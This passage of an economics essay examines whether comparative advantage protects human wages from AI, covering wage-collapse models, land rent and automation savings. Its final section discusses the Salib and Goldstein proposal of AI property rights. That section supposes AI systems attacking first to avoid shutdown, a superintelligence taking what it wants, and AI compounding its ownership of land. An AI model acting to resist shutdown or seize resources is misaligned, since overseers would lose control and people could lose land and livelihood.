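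The two then found that they agreed on most of the argument. If something in nature limits the number of AI systems, people should have plenty of work. Governments could get the same result by limiting the electricity that data centres use. Or they could share out wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone from the proceeds, in which case people might not need jobs. Without any of these, many people could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI also replaced every human skill. Newman did not expect a natural limit. They still differed mainly over how fast the world can build chip factories, which can't be worked out from trade theory.

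A 2026 Econlib article argues that a natural limit is close, because the parts of a chip can shrink only about 140-fold before they reach the width of an atom. The article treats this as the remaining gain in density, but shrinking every part 140-fold in both length and width would fit nearly 20,000 times as many into the same area. Companies can also make more chips. The article concedes that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains from trade. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a forum post from the same year, adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

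### Human-level AI or superintelligence

In some of the later debate, the two sides were discussing different kinds of AI. Critics argued that comparative advantage is not a good reason to believe that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would leave people in peace. Some defenders replied that they were talking about human-level AI and the near-future job market, where the theory is reasonable to discuss.

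Which assumption is at risk depends on the kind of AI. With human-level AI that people own, the outcome depends mainly on how cheaply companies can add more of it. In a model with ten humans and ten AI systems, the humans have useful work, but that may not last if the number of AI systems grows to ten million. A superintelligence might not have to trade, because it might be able to take what it wanted.

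Critics often say that people don't trade with ants. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the reply that even a vastly superior being has opportunity costs and might find uses for the ants. Another defender pointed out that people would happily supply mosquitoes with stored blood if the mosquitoes agreed to stop biting. On this view, people don't trade with mosquitoes because mosquitoes can't make agreements, not because people are stronger. This is a good answer to the claim that the strong never trade with the weak. But people would have to supply the blood every year and exterminate the mosquitoes only once. If extermination became cheap enough, people might choose it even if mosquitoes could keep a promise.

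### Wages when AI can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) also models what happens to wages as machines take over the last human tasks. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. The model divides all work into small tasks that need different amounts of computation. People can do any of them, while machines can do only those that need less computation than a threshold, which rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so too little of one limits what the rest can produce.

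Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation lowers pay by crowding workers into the remaining human tasks, while investment makes those tasks more valuable by supplying more machines. Workers lose their advantage once the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, workers lose it once machines can do more than 10 of every 11 tasks. Wages can therefore collapse while some tasks still need a human.

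| Scenario | Progress of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
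| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After wages collapse, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, since either could do the next task. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage falls 64 percent, from about 1.4 to 0.5. In the baseline AGI scenario, the wage stays at that level while output grows by 18 percent a year.

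Wages can keep growing in versions of the model where society reserves enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or where AI also speeds up research. Another version bears directly on Smith's argument, because in it compute may earn very high returns at first but earns no more than other capital once investors have built enough of it. Korinek and Suh add that this adjustment could take a long time.

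Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and gives the name supplementary to all other work. Producing energy is a bottleneck, while supplementary work perhaps includes hospitality and crafts. In the long run, compute takes over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work.

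If people alone did some bottleneck task, the amount of it done would stay fixed while everything else grew, so the economy would gain by using compute for that task too. This seems to contradict Ricardo, whose theory might suggest that people and AI would each specialise. Restrepo compares AI to a large country that trades with a small one. The large country makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

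The price of compute therefore limits wages. If replicating an hour of someone's work takes $20 of compute, no employer will pay more than $20 for that hour, however rich the economy becomes. Wages stay above zero, but labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as compute grows. Once there is 99 times as much compute as it would take to replicate all human work, workers receive at most about 1 percent of income.

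Restrepo's figures also suggest how long compute might remain scarce. He puts the world's capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so all computers together could match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If capacity doubled every year, it would match 8 billion brains in 16 to 23 years. The scarcity could end sooner, because an AI system may need much less computation than a whole brain to do someone's job.

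How wages reach their new level depends on what limits automation. If compute is the limit, workers move gradually from one task to another and total wages rise. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can lower the pay of a whole occupation at once.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before any automation. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a comment on the paper, considers it much less certain that workers would benefit, because today's economy is already partly automated. In Korinek and Suh's model, for example, the wage is 0.5 with no automation, 1.4 at the partly automated starting point and 0.5 again once machines can do everything. Workers would then earn as much as they would have without any automation,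 but almost two-thirds less than at the starting point.

Automation that stops short of this point can raise wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that more automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied, even as labour's share of income falls. They attribute 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also model only partial automation up to 2030, and in their modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. Rising wages in the next few years would be consistent with both these papers and the early part of the scenarios that end in collapse.

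### Owners and tenants

The zone without AI would need land, which Restrepo's proof leaves out. He acknowledges that the argument about wages fails if people in the zone must compete with AI for a scarce resource. But he argues that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that total income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise. His reason is that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but not everyone owns land.

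Suppose a person grows one meal an hour on a plot of land, and a data centre would pay five meals an hour to use the same plot. If the person is a tenant, the landlord can now charge five meals an hour, which is more than the tenant can grow. The tenant has to leave, even though their skill and the soil are unchanged. If the person owns the plot, the same offer makes them better off, because they can stop farming, rent out the land and have four more meals an hour than before.

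Owning one-fifth of the plot would be enough, because the rent would come to one meal an hour, the same as farming used to provide. A person who sold that share and spent the money would soon be in the tenant's position.

The data centre's payments can buy meals only if someone still grows the food. If too many farms became data centres, food prices would rise until farming was again the most profitable use of some plots. But only enough land would stay in farming to feed the people who could pay. Former tenants with nothing to sell could not buy food, so their hunger would not keep any land in farming. Merchants likewise exported grain from Ireland during the famine, when the hungry could not pay for it.

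Gains from trade don't guarantee subsistence once the tenant can no longer live by working alone. The tenant may still find a job and have a comparative advantage in it. But if the job saves the employer only half a meal's worth of compute an hour, it will pay no more than half a meal an hour.

In Korinek and Suh's model, a resource that nobody can produce more of also lowers wages. When they add such a resource to the business-as-usual scenario and give it a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years instead of rising forever, and labor stops being scarce after 25. With the same discount and depreciation rates, the wage eventually settles at 0.14 instead of 0.5. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* also treats land and energy as the final constraints. Its author guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a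 2 in 3 chance within 100.

However, automation does not necessarily raise rents. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, finds that land rent rises only if people spend less in total on the goods that machines make cheaply. Suppose an economy has 100 units of basic resources and uses 40 to make such goods. People consume the other 60 directly and, because they value land as much as these resources, also pay 60 in rent. Automation then halves the resources needed to make each good. If people buy the same amount as before, production uses only 20 units and rent rises to 80. If they buy three times as much, production uses 60 units and rent falls to 40. Song used AI extensively for the mathematics and left a final human check of the proofs for later, but this result follows from adding up what people spend.

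In Song's model, land ownership also makes a large difference to how much land a person can use. When people value land and other consumption equally, and their demand for cheap goods is satisfied, the share of land a person can use is the average of their share of land ownership and their share of other purchasing power. Someone with 1 percent of other purchasing power can rent 0.5 percent of the land if they own none, or use 1 percent if they also own 1 percent.

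Low wages would not make people poor if they had other income. Mechanize's *Life after work* predicts that wages will collapse but living standards will rise sharply, because people will live on investments, rent and government payments. Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between wages and income is sound. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that redistribution could even become easier. Governments now hesitate to tax productive people heavily in case they work less. That concern would matter less if machines did the work, though a government would still have to want to redistribute.

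### When automation pays for itself

People without land or shares could try to buy some while they still earn wages. For a time, investors may need workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when this need ends. They describe AI as "artificial labour", which does a worker's job but that people can own and accumulate like capital. Automation reaches "breakaway" when the owners of machines and AI can pay for all further automation from their own savings.

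For example, suppose workers earn 60 of an economy's 100 units of income and save 10 percent of it, while owners earn 40 and save 30 percent. The workers save 6 and the owners save 12. If continued automation costs 15, it needs some of the workers' savings. If automation then shifts 15 units of income from workers to owners, the owners earn 55 and save 16.5, which is enough even if the cost has risen to 16. It would also be enough if total output had fallen to 98, provided the owners still received 55. Edhan and Hellman likewise find that, in their model, automation can become financially self-sufficient even while it makes the economy slightly less productive.

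Breakaway is different from reproductive independence because it can happen while people still own every machine and do all the repairs. In the extension model, AI's growth would still come from people, but only from its owners. Everyone else would have lost a source of influence, possibly earlier than they expected. Edhan and Hellman show that investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful.

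AI's effect on wages depends on whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive. Average pay and surveys of people who still have jobs can mislead, because they leave out people who lost theirs. If 100 jobs that each pay 1 unit become 20 jobs that each pay 2, average pay doubles, but workers' total income falls from 100 to 40.

### Trade that harms outsiders

Trade that benefits both parties can still harm someone who takes no part in it. The 2005 model of Neanderthal extinction by the economists Richard Horan, Erwin Bulte and Jason Shogren rests on this idea. In the model, Neanderthals and modern humans hunt the same animals, but only modern humans divide their labour and trade with one another.

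For example, in a band of two people, one could kill 4 animals a month by hunting full-time and the other could kill 1. They are equally good at making clothes. If each spends half the month on each job, they kill 2.5 animals in total. If the better hunter only hunts and the other makes clothes for both, they have just as many clothes and kill 4 animals, which is 60 percent more.

More meat lets the band raise more children, who grow up to hunt the same herds. The Neanderthals find less game each year, even if nobody attacks them and each of them hunts better than the average modern human. The model shows that gains from trade within one population can speed up the exclusion of another. It does not show that this happened to the Neanderthals, because it assumes the difference in trading that produces the result.

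If AI is a rival population, its members could trade with one another. An AI system that designed chips might exchange its work with one that ran mines, and both would have more to spend on land and electricity. People would face higher prices for land and electricity as a result, even if no AI system ever cheated them. In the extension model, the owners of AI could raise prices for everyone else by trading mainly among themselves.

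People outside this trade could also specialise and exchange goods with one another, as they do now. A community of farmers, builders and nurses does not need AI as a customer, but it needs energy and somewhere to live. It would be safe only if others could not take these or outbid the community for them. The groups with secure land in Chu's model are in this position.

### Property rights for AI systems

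Today an AI system can't be a party to a contract in its own right. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They proposed this to keep humans safe rather than for the welfare of AI.

Salib and Goldstein argue that human-level AI systems whose goals differ from people's would be in a prisoner's dilemma with humans. Each side would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace. People would have reason to shut the AI down before it could act against them, and the AI would have reason to act first.

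Trade could change this by making peace more valuable. Suppose a successful attack would bring an AI system 50 units once, while trade would bring it 5 units a year. If it expected to trade for more than ten years, it would gain more by keeping the peace. It could only expect this if people had to keep their bargains. Without legal rights, it might do a year's work and have no remedy if the customer refused to pay. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that a right not to be harmed, such as some animals have, would do little for human safety, while ordinary commercial rights could do a lot.

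The proposal would also move AI away from the extension model. An AI system that owned its earnings could pay for its own computers and copies, and its operator could no longer simply cancel the account. This would bring the system closer to having its own growth term in the competition equations. Smith's case for well-paid jobs assumes that humans own AI and receive its profits, and he warns that AI might one day successfully demand ownership of its means of production.

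In the land example, a human who rents a plot to a data centre still receives the rent, but an AI system with property rights could buy the plot. If it reinvested a return of 5 percent a year, its holdings would double about every 14 years, while a person who spent the same return would own no more than before. As with the depositors in Hardin's bank, one could end up owning almost everything even if both dealt honestly with each other.

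Salib and Goldstein point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which are not human either. That makes the proposal less strange, but a corporation's profits usually belong to human shareholders, directly or through other institutions. An AI system's profits would not have to go to any human, although a government could tax them.

The argument that trade would keep the peace works while people have something to sell and an attack would be risky. If wages fell to the price of a little compute, trade with people might bring the AI system 0.1 units a year instead of 5, and the same attack would be worth 500 years of trade. The proposal is therefore more convincing for AI systems of roughly human ability than for a superintelligence. A government could try to limit the danger by letting AI systems earn money and enforce contracts but not buy land or power stations. That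 would protect some of what people need to live, but it would also give AI systems less to lose by breaking the peace.
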